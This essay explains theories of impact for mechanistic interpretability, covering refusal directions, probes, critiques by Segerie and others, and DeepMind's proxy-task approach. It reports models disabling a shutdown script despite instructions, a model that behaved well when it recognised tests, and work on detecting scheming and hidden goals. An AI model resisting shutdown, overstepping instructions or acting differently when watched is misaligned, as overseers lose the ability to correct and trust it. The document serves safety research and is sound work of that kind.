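# Theories of impact for mechanistic interpretability and the experiments they require

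## What mechanistic interpretability is and what a theory of impact claims

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations to explain how they produce its behaviour. It is needed because a large language model's rules for answering a question come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and the finished numbers have no labels explaining what they do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the work as reverse engineering the algorithm from these numbers, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

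Many mechanistic interpretability researchers expect their work to reduce the risk from advanced AI. In 2022, Neel Nanda, who later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a list of ways it might do so, and researchers still disagree about which of them would work.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The list starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer of the network adds to it. The layer's attention component, made of several "heads", adds information from this token and earlier ones, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of further processing. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the network computes for a given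 input are called activations, unlike the weights, which are set in training and are the same for every input.

A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where each axis is a single neuron. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, although researchers first hoped that each would stand for one. The leading explanation, which Bereska and Gavves set out, is superposition. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons. The directions interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm because most concepts are absent from most inputs. A feature is a basic unit of what the network represents,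 and researchers usually work on the assumption that features are directions in activation space.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a behaviour. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for a small task in the language model GPT-2, finishing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Gao (2025) points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that this circuit had more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained.

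### The working tools, with refusal as the example

Chat models decline some requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a trace of this in 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's words. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

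r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate for r. The researchers used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that controlled refusal best and changed other behaviour least.

To test it, they added r to the activations x at one layer (x′ = x + r) while the models read and answered harmless requests. The models began to refuse these requests. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

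A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering is one kind of **causal intervention**, in which the experimenter changes an activation while keeping the input fixed, then observes the output. Ablation is another kind, which removes something from the model, such as a direction r. To ablate r, the experimenter subtracts from each activation x its projection onto r, giving x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to find out which component accounts for the difference between the two runs.

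A **probe** is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set contains a request the model should decline because it cannot know the answer, a request it should decline on safety grounds, and an innocuous counterpart to each. Across six models, probes distinguished the unknowable requests from their counterparts with about 95% accuracy and the unsafe requests from theirs with 82 to 86% accuracy.

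Probes need labelled examples, so they find only what somebody thought to label, and their results depend on the choice of labels. Bereska and Gavves describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first labelled the pieces "black" and "white", and could not read the board from the model's activations with a linear probe. When Nanda relabelled the pieces as the current player's and the opponent's, a linear probe worked.

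A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The sum always loses some of the original activation. People then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

All of these are white-box methods, meaning they need access to a model's weights or activations to read or change them. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Examples include questioning the model, rewording a prompt and reading the written reasoning. Black-box methods tend to take fewer resources, which makes them the natural alternatives to every white-box tool.

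### Reading, changing and explaining

These tools can read a property with a probe, change a behaviour with a steering vector, or help explain a computation. An explanation of refusal, for example, would name the components that write the refusal direction, state what in the request they respond to, and trace how later components turn the direction into the words of a refusal. It would also have to make predictions that could fail. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the production of causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. By that standard, an accurate probe is useful but is not itself an explanation, although the term "mechanistic interpretability" is commonly used more loosely.

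Researchers can read a property from a model's activations, or change the model's behavior, without explaining how the model works internally. A probe requires some pattern in the activations that accompanies the property on the inputs where people use the probe. Steering requires later layers to respond to the change in activations. Similarly, a doctor can measure a fever with a thermometer and lower it with aspirin without identifying the infection.

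Arditi and colleagues could induce refusal in every model they tried, but they wrote that the meaning of the direction they used to do this was unclear. It might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell some of these readings apart. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model answers no without steering, and it still tended to answer no when steered along the refusal direction. Steering along a different direction, extracted from the last token of the user's instruction, pushed the model towards agreeing that the request was harmful. So the refusal direction, which earlier work had often treated as the model's representation of harm, seems to be more closely tied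 to declining a request than to judging it harmful.

Later results suggest that successful steering is compatible with several different accounts of what happens inside a model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a tail of specialised ones, which steering alone would not have revealed. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger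 and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

Reading a model with probes has a related weakness. Son and colleagues trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on unknowable requests, but probes trained on unknowable requests were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The second group had scored higher than the first on the kind of data they were trained on, so a high score there did not predict how well a probe would work on the other kind.

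Whether this matters depends on the intended use. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness direction into a filter for unsafe requests, and it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built for that purpose. Such a filter may be enough for familiar kinds of input, but knowing whether it will still work on a new model or an untested kind of input requires something closer to an explanation.

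### Theories of impact and backchaining

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk. Outside AI it is usually called a "theory of change", which Stanford Impact Labs' *Unlocking Research Potential* defines as a framework of the steps and assumptions that link research to its desired outcomes. The template in the Agile Initiative's *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026) goes from inputs and activities to outputs, outcomes, a goal and an impact, and it lists the assumptions so that the team can assess the risk in each. According to the guide, research teams have the most trouble with outcomes, meaning what other people will do with the findings. Interpretability has the same difficulty, since a probe with a known accuracy is an output, while the outcome is a decision that someone makes differently because of it.

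Backchaining means planning such a chain backwards, from a desired outcome to the decision, the claim and the experiment that it depends on. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, an essay that recommends the practice, starts from the goal of lowering the odds that superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. It identifies two routes to that goal, which are making people more likely to build such a system safely and making them less likely to build it unsafely. The essay places some kinds of mechanistic interpretability on the first route and rejects any plan that helps with neither. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), an assignment from a training programme in AI safety, also encouraged participants to evaluate critically the theory of change behind their own projects.

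This exercise is useful because short theories depend on long chains of unstated assumptions. One example is *we check the model and release it only if it is safe*. For interpretability to lower the risk in this way, at least the following must be true.

1. Somebody has defined "unsafe" precisely enough to look for it: a hidden goal, say, or a readiness to lie to the operator.
2. The flaw leaves a trace in the weights or activations that the checkers examine, and does not surface only in situations they never create.
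3. The tool responds to the flaw itself and not to a close neighbour, as refusal turned out to be a neighbour of harmfulness.
4. The tool still works on this model, which is newer and perhaps more capable than the ones on which its makers developed it.
5. It misses few enough flaws that a clean result is informative.
6. A cheaper black-box test would not have given the same answer. If it would, the developer could have learnt as much without the interpretability research.
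7. The person who can stop the release sees the result, believes it and acts on it, with a launch date near and competitors close behind.
8. Holding the model back makes the world safer. It may not, if the developer keeps using the model internally, or retrains it until the check comes back clean while the flaw remains, or if a rival ships something just as bad.

Half of these eight claims concern the tool. The others concern definitions, rival methods, management and competition, and even perfect probe accuracy would not settle them. If each claim had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all eight hold would be about 43%. That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because most of the claims can hold partially. For example, a check that catches a third of flawed models is worth having, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

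### The ambitious aim and the pragmatic aim

How much understanding does a chain like this need? Researchers give two broad answers, and they set the field different aims.

The ambitious aim is to reverse engineer neural networks almost completely. Olah (2023), in an informal note on the field's long-term goals, presented the research on superposition as a foundation for this aim. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, states the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, but concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition and proposes to measure progress by increasingly strict tests. In one, the researcher replaces the model's real activations with those that the proposed explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. In another, the researcher disables everything outside the proposed circuit. Gao writes that every existing technique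 scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to work with weaker ones. Gao's team has made progress on those, and can now explain behaviours about as complex as the GPT-2 name task with about six attention channels and neurons, though in models that it trained from scratch to be easy to interpret.

The pragmatic aim is to solve safety problems with a partial understanding of the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved to this aim from the ambitious one. The paper's leading example comes from Anthropic, where a model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, some of the misbehaviour reappeared, although their understanding of the model's internals was very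 incomplete. Researchers with the pragmatic aim use the simplest method that works, including black-box methods. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they should measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models, chosen because success should indicate progress on the real goal.

The aims are not sharply distinct. One reader replied to Gao that no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader added that if the ambitious aim is reduced to finding answers that are more robust than the alternatives, it is hard to see why it isn't pragmatic. The DeepMind team says its proposal is broader than classic mechanistic interpretability.

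In the release check, the two aims differ most in the reason for trusting the tool on a new model. Researchers pursuing the ambitious aim would trust it because they know how the model computes what the tool detects, while those pursuing the pragmatic aim would trust it because it had succeeded on models whose flaws the testers already knew.

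## The published lists of theories and the general case against them

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (March 2022) lists 19 arguments that Nanda, then at Anthropic, had heard for how interpretability would reduce existential risk. He credits several to an earlier post in which Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, set out Olah's views. Nanda called his thoughts scattered and early, said some entries overlapped, and later estimated that he had spent one to three hours on the list. It was never the field's considered case for itself, though critics sometimes treat it that way. It still became the usual reference. Dozens of later posts link to it, and its most thorough critic answers it entry by entry.

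That critic, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, counts 20 entries in Nanda's list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), and some online copies print the list without numbers. Nanda's count of 19 is correct if three items are sub-points, two of entry 6 (using evidence of a danger to recruit researchers, and using it to argue for a slowdown) and one of entry 18 (auditing a training run). Nanda's remark that informed oversight overlaps with "7" then correctly refers to improving human feedback, and Segerie's cross-references to entries 9, 10, 12, 15 and 16 also fit.

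### The 19 entries by decision

Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate each theory out of ten, and warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously. The table gives the resulting ranks and sorts the entries by the decision each would change. A "misaligned" model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Decision | No. | Theory | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | Auditing: check a trained model for misalignment and deploy it only if it seems safe | 3 |
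| | 4 | Auditing for deception: look only for signs of deception, a lower bar than a full audit | 2 |
| | 15 | Microscope AI: learn from a model's internals how it does a task, then do the task without deploying it | 17 |
| Monitoring | 16 | Training AIs to interpret other AIs: have aligned models near human level inspect more powerful ones | 9 |
| Research priorities | 1 | Force multiplier: see why a model gives misaligned answers, so that other safety research goes faster | 1 |
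| | 6 | Evidence about threat models: look for real examples of dangers that theorists have predicted | 4 |
| Training | 7 | Improving human feedback: train models to do the right thing for the right reasons | 8 |
| | 8 | Informed oversight: check for alignment at each step of a recursive training scheme | 5 |
| | 9 | Tools in the loss function: make an interpretability tool part of the score that training optimises | 13 |
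| | 18 | Intervening on training: catch misalignment early, before the model can hide it | 6 |
| | 19 | Eliciting latent knowledge: favour models whose behaviour has a short explanation, to get at what they really know | 10 |
| Forecasting | 2 | Better prediction of future systems: find principles that carry over from present models to later ones | 7 |
| | 17 | Forecasting discontinuities: predict or detect sudden jumps in capability or alignment | 11 |
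| Policy or cooperation | 5 | Cooperation: let developers trust one another because they can inspect one another's systems | 19 |
| | 10 | Norm setting: make interpreting a model part of the due diligence before release | 12 |
| | 11 | Regulation: give regulators tools with which to write and enforce better rules | 18 |
| None named | 12 | Cultural shift 1: a field that understands its models better will avoid more failures | 14 |
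| | 13 | Cultural shift 2: a field that expects understanding will notice how little it has | 16 |
| | 14 | "Epistemic learned helplessness": understanding black-box systems must surely help somehow | 15 |

The group ranked the force multiplier first, auditing for deception second and auditing third. Auditing was the most disputed of the highly rated entries. Nanda was keen on checking a finished model but doubted that a tool would keep working if it were used in training, because the model might learn to defeat it. Others in the group held the opposite view. The entries on policy and cooperation ranked 12th, 18th and 19th.

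Entry 16 is the only one listed under monitoring, and it fits only loosely. It specifies only who would inspect models, and those inspectors could just as well check a model before release. No entry on the list concerns watching a deployed model while it works.

Entries 12 to 14 don't specify any decision. For the second cultural shift, Nanda quotes Olah's analogy that people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. Noticing this would not keep the bridge closed unless somebody also refused to open it. In entry 14, Nanda gives no theory and instead asks in what world understanding would fail to help. Segerie replies that it fails to help enough in a world where money and researchers are limited.

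The top-ranked entry, "force multiplier", is not much more definite. It covers any finding that helps any other safety researcher, so it is very hard to refute or to use in planning research. A usable version would specify which researcher or team the finding helps and which decision they would make differently because of it.

Nanda thought he could shorten the list substantially, and several entries do overlap. Entry 4 is a narrower version of entry 3, and entry 17 is a narrower version of entry 2. Entry 8 applies entry 7 to recursive training, as Nanda notes. Entry 19 is one way of carrying out entry 9, because it includes the length of an explanation in the loss.

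The overlap in the theories' wording matters less than their dependence on the same technical achievement. Auditing, cooperation, norm setting, regulation and the audit of a training run all need a check that can show that a model is safe, as well as show that one is unsafe. A regulator cannot usefully require an audit that nobody knows how to perform, and a developer cannot rely on one to trust a rival's system. If no such check is possible, all these theories lose most of their value. Entries 4 and 6 require less, since a single well-documented case of deception would already be useful.

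In a later review of his own post, Nanda defended having many theories in mind rather than planning backwards from one specific and fragile chain. This advice is sound to the extent that the theories can fail separately, but the 19 entries amount to fewer than 19 separate chances of success.

### What the later lists dropped and added

*Another list of theories of impact for interpretability* came out in April 2022, and in May Evan Murphy published *Interpretability's Alignment-Solving Potential*, which analyzes seven scenarios. Solving alignment, the standard in Murphy's title, is higher than Nanda's standard of impact, because a finding can speed up other people's research without coming close to solving alignment.

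*Impact stories for model internals* (2023) grew out of a session at a workshop for AI researchers that summer. Its list of 11 entries omits cooperation between developers, norms and regulation, and includes forecasting only as part of "scientific understanding". Most of the additions are things researchers could do to a particular model, such as editing its internals to change its behaviour or using them to construct inputs on which it fails. Another addition is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an answer that the model reached by an unusual internal process, even if nobody can say what the process was. This is the monitoring theory that Nanda's list lacked, and it was among the session participants' favourites, along with auditing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

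The exercise also included three questions about each entry: how much human understanding it needs, how complete the explanation has to be, and whether it requires examining a model's internals at all. For an audit, the answer to the second question depends on the result. A crude method is sufficient if it finds a dangerous capability, but if it finds nothing, the developer has learnt little, because ruling the capability out takes a very thorough search.

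Google DeepMind's interpretability team took that difference to heart in December 2025, when it published a shorter list to accompany its pragmatic vision. Three theories lead it:

- *Science of misalignment*: working out whether a model that took a harmful action was scheming or merely confused, since the two call for very different responses.
- *Empowering other areas of safety*: for example, suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, or showing researchers what a safety technique really changed.
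- *Preventing egregiously misaligned actions*: getting useful work out of a model that may be misaligned, partly with cheap probes that run while it works.

The team also lists using internals to influence training as an emerging area, but warns that better training data is an extremely strong baseline. Monitoring, nearly absent in 2022, had become one of three main uses.

The team deliberately dropped the aim of proving a model aligned beyond reasonable doubt. It considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so it aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". This gives up the strong form of entry 3 and weakens any theory that depends on it. The team also leaves out microscope AI, regulation and trust between developers. It keeps a small part of entry 6, remarking that rigorous evidence of scheming would help people react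 properly to a warning, including people who want AI progress to slow down.

Nanda, who leads this team, had shifted his expectations the same way. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, summed up the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Segerie's general objections

Segerie taught interpretability and thought he had steered too many students into it. His main claim is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In his appendix, he calls it "not the most direct way" to help with auditing, human feedback, norm setting, cooperation, a slowdown or cultural change. He thinks somebody who wants developers to cooperate should work on governance, and somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot misbehaves should question the chatbot. He points to a survey of expert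 opinion with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, none of which mentions interpretability. He had also organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, a problem for which interpretability tools ought to be useful, but nobody used the tools even though he had nudged participants towards them. He concedes that this is weak evidence.

The objection calls for a comparison between methods, but most of Segerie's evidence concerns which methods practitioners used in 2023. That evidence is informative where a black-box method already works. It is much less useful for judging theories about models that can deceive a questioner, because people expect the established method to fail there. Segerie would avoid that case by having developers build systems that reason in readable English and govern them so that deception is unlikely to arise. He prefers this to relying on a tool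 to interpret a hostile model's internals.

He also objects to the number of aims. Optimising for several objectives at once is hard, so a programme meant to serve audits, forecasts, regulation and outreach will probably serve each of them worse than a project designed for it. Defenders can fairly answer that a general tool often has several uses, and its makers did not have to choose between them. But a long list of theories still means that no project ever counts as a failure, because a researcher whose project fails under one theory can always justify it by another.

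Interpretability may also do harm by speeding up AI capabilities. Segerie mentions that research on induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, had already contributed to better architectures. He adds that a method much like the "logit lens", which reads off a model's provisional answer at its middle layers, had found its practical use in making models run faster. He expects more capability gains of this kind, because capabilities, unlike safety, have clear metrics. Bereska and Gavves's review also lists capability gains and dual use among the risks.

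The other kind of harm is false assurance. Segerie recalls that spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads gave him a strong feeling of understanding, which he now distrusts. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, look convincing, but tests found most of them misleading. Segerie also suspects that some safety research at large companies mainly serves to make capability research look legitimate. Even real understanding would not be enough to make a system safe, since physicists know exactly how an atomic bomb works and it is still dangerous.

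These two harms are in tension, because an interpretability result has to be right about the model to speed up capabilities, but gives false assurance when it is wrong or badly incomplete. Segerie can hold both only if insights are good enough to make models faster well before they are good enough to certify one. He believes this, and it may be true, but it is a prediction about which use will come first, and two or three examples do not establish it.

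Segerie's last general complaint is about how many people choose interpretability. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, 14 of 16 projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the organisation Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. An ARENA organiser disputed the first figure as evidence, writing that the final projects exist to teach engineering and group work, and that participants often picked interpretability because they had spent weeks around people who did it. The figure therefore measures what beginners practise on rather than what they later work on. Richard Ngo, who rejects most of Segerie's reasoning, nevertheless took the numbers as a sign that junior researchers were probably overweighting the field.

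Segerie still wanted a "non-zero" number of researchers in the field. He thought its best use so far was outreach, because students find it fascinating and it can show the public how little anyone understands about AI systems.

### Engineering standards and complexity

Stephen Casper, himself an interpretability researcher, had been making a related case since February 2023, when he began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that the field should judge its results as an engineer would, by whether a tool helps with a job, with no extra credit for difficulty or elegance. By that standard, he found four faults in mechanistic work: papers relied on hand-picked examples, studied toy tasks, depended on long hours of expert labour that could not scale to large models, and produced almost nothing that engineers used.

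The most fundamental objection is that success on toy tasks is poor evidence about harder ones. If a person can write a short program to solve a task, they can also guess what the network's solution looks like, which is the hardest part of explaining it. But neural networks are needed for tasks that people cannot write programs for, and there researchers have no ready hypothesis to test.

Casper's remedy was to make tools compete on practical tasks, such as predicting how a model will handle new inputs, changing its behaviour by editing its internals, or replacing the network with a simpler program recovered from it. He wanted exploratory research to continue, provided that researchers labelled it as exploratory and could describe how it might lead to something useful. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* later gained an instalment titled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*,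 so he evidently still considered the question open.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend scaling down the resources that go to mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will not work out, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. One of their arguments is about compression. A leading model's abilities are stored in terabytes of data, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If that much compression were possible, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Compression also discards the long tail of unusual cases, where much of a model's skill and much of its danger lie.

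*The limited upside of interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The behaviour of a complex agent in a complex environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict it faster than running the agent. If so, detailed knowledge of the agent's parts would not replace experiments, although coarser models of the whole agent might still make robust predictions.

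Both arguments are stronger against explaining a whole model than against answering one question about it. A plane crash can have a short explanation even though the plane does not. Similarly, it may be possible to answer whether a model planted a flaw in a piece of code on purpose without explaining the whole model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's track record, and judge its returns to be "roughly nonexistent". They describe saliency maps that barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, and a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one pattern until researchers tried a second dataset. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, and the components the team identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse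 than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind announced it was giving them lower priority.

The two instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. It is a white-box approach, and the refusal direction is an example of what it works with. They therefore object specifically to explaining models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, and their view on this is close to that of the pragmatists at Google DeepMind. The objection about unusual cases also applies to their own method, since a direction averaged over a hundred or so typical prompts is not guaranteed to work on an unusual one.

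### Replies, and what Segerie took back

Nanda wrote that he largely agreed with the responses to Segerie from Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. A longer answer, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, begins by arguing that one plausible future in which interpretability noticeably improves safety is enough to refute the claim that it will not do so in the vast majority of possible futures. The post then addresses three sweeping doubts.

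One objection is that a capable model could hide its deception from any inspector. Cryptographic proofs show that perfect hiding is possible, but they concern programs in general. Training produces only programs that a network can learn, and these may be far from the worst case. Similarly, engineers verify versions of the Linux kernel even though no method can verify every possible program.

Another objection is that a full inventory of a model's parts would take too many resources. The post accepts this but argues that safety may not need an inventory, because the different scales of a complex system often barely affect one another. For example, an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without following the vibrations in its steel. If deception is a large-scale behaviour, and only a handful of such behaviours are active at each token, checking every token for deception might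 take little compute.

The post concedes the most on the remaining doubt, which is about time. It says that strange and powerful AI will very likely arrive before even messy tools for tracking deception, but that mild extensions of present methods might be enough.

By its own account, none of these stories is more than 50% likely, and none shows that interpretability matters more than coordination or black-box testing. They refute the view that interpretability should be dismissed entirely, which Segerie never proposed. He disagrees with the field about how many people should work on interpretability and what they give up by doing so. A merely plausible story cannot settle that disagreement, because it doesn't show how valuable interpretability is relative to other work.

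In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford responds to the claim that the work has produced nothing. He rejects the argument from complexity, saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans and should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. He also lists improvements that came out of interpretability, such as an image classifier that set a record after its makers used a new attribution method in 2013, and better sequence models that drew on the discovery of induction heads. Segerie's critique also cites the second example but counts it against interpretability, because he and Potts disagree about whether a more capable model is a benefit.

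Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of circuits or activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on a massive programme of adversarial testing, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail. Anthropic's use of steering against test awareness came after he wrote this.

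Segerie reviewed his own post more than a year after publishing it and graded his claims by how confident he still was in them. He thought he had probably been wrong to call interpretability harmful for its effect on capabilities, and clearly wrong to say the world was too uncoordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work. He considered it less important than before that research effort was spread over too many aims. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he wished he had been more charitable about the indirect value of understanding models. He kept his complaint about junior researchers but welcomed that ARENA and similar programmes had since broadened their teaching.

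He also kept his main objection, though with less confidence. He still could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that did a practical job better than the classical alternatives on anything but a toy task.

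## How to work back from a theory of impact to an experiment

Answering Segerie's remaining objection requires comparing interpretability tools with the classical alternatives, and the comparison matters only if its result would change what somebody does. Backchaining is a way to find such a comparison before spending months on a tool. The list below applies its seven steps to the release check.

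1. Name the outcome. Here, it is that fewer dangerous models reach the public.
2. Name the decision owner, meaning the person or body whose choice the result should change, and name the choice. An executive, say, chooses between releasing the model and holding it back.
3. List the claims that must all hold for the research to improve that choice. The release check had eight, from a precise definition of "unsafe" to an executive who acts on a warning.
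4. Find a claim that is both uncertain and testable, such as the claim that the tool still works on a model newer than the ones on which its makers developed it.
5. Name the best method that does without interpretability. For a release check, this is probably a team that questions the model and reads its written reasoning.
6. Design a test of the tool against that method, on the same models and with the same amount of time.
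7. Write down, before running the test, which result would change the choice and which would end the project.

Keeping only the claims that are both uncertain and testable shortens the list considerably. Whether a competitor would release something just as bad is uncertain, but no experiment on a model will settle it. It is easy to test whether a probe can separate honest from dishonest answers in its own training data, but hardly anybody doubts that some probe can. Some claims about people are also easy to test. For example, a researcher can ask the executive in advance what she would do with each possible result. If she would release the model either way, the experiment cannot change her choice.

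The written commitment keeps a disappointed researcher from justifying the project afterwards by another theory from the long lists.

### From a North Star to a proxy task

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind published its own version of this procedure in December 2025. The team starts from a theory of change, picks a "North Star" within it, and translates the North Star into a proxy task. A North Star is a stepping-stone goal towards advanced AI going well. It usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, hence the need for a proxy. The team's examples include these:

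| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Catch an AI that is scheming against its developers | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a known goal into a model and have researchers who do not know the goal try to extract it |
| Catch an AI that is scheming against its developers | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that today's models tell in natural settings, for example about having faked a test |
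| Improve how developers fine-tune models | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data where every example contains such a cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

Nanda explains that the two parts guard against different mistakes. Researchers easily fool themselves, and an objective task helps ensure that their insights are true. The North Star is there to prevent insights that are true but useless.

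The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the North Star. If not, they need a different task. Even a task that passes can become a misleading measure of progress once people optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would score excellently on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on a different kind of data, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the North Star.

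The DeepMind team has the same worry about a task it likes. Marks and colleagues asked investigators to look for a hidden goal in a model and gave them a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the successful solutions amounted to a fancy text search, and the team thinks it is highly unclear whether these would work on a real hidden goal.

Some problems have no good proxy yet, and the team thinks that waiting is usually best in these cases. For example, detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words is extremely important in the team's view, but it does not know what such models will look like.

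The proxy task can also come at the end of a project. In curiosity-driven work, the team explores for a period set in advance, ideally two weeks, and then looks for an objective task that can validate its findings. If it cannot find one, it may extend the period once, again by a fixed amount, before moving on. The evidence should include more than interpretability concepts. For example, a steering vector that changes the model's behaviour is stronger evidence than a feature whose label suggests that it represents test awareness.

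None of the examples in the table has a decision owner. This may matter little to a team inside an AI company, which can give its results directly to the colleagues who train and test the models. A researcher outside the company has more reason to ask who would use a method for extracting hidden goals, and what they would do after finding such a goal.

### The simplest method first

The DeepMind team recommends that researchers start a proxy task with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and develop something more complicated only when these fail. The team followed this rule when it investigated why models sometimes resist shutdown. A model solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learnt that it would shut down when it requested the next problem. The terminal also contained a shutdown script, which models sometimes disabled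 even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown looks like self-preservation. Applying white-box methods to the model would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers read its reasoning first. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. The researchers then stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. This answered their question, so they stopped there. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion does not explain the behavior of every model.

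A researcher who follows this rule gets the baseline with little extra work, since a few days of trying simple methods show what a new tool would have to beat. The team considers this comparison crucial when a project contributes a method. For a project that contributes an explanation, the team mainly wants predictions that could have failed, such as that a particular small change to the prompt will stop the model from deceiving. But the team thinks most of interpretability's contributions to safety are methods, because an explanation of a model that is very different from future systems is seldom useful in itself.

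The rule is less reliable for deciding which tools will be needed later. Gemini's written reasoning made its confusion obvious, and a model that concealed its reasons would have been much harder to investigate with the same simple methods. A developer who expects such models needs other tools before the simple methods fail, and a fair comparison on today's models may underrate those tools.

One remedy is to handicap the simple methods. For example, the DeepMind team suggests that researchers avoid looking at the outputs of the model they are studying and show them only to a weaker model. This simulates a future in which people may be unable to judge a superhuman AI's outputs reliably. If a white-box tool outperforms the simple methods under this handicap, the result is relevant to that future problem, provided the handicap resembles it.

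### Results that somebody can act on

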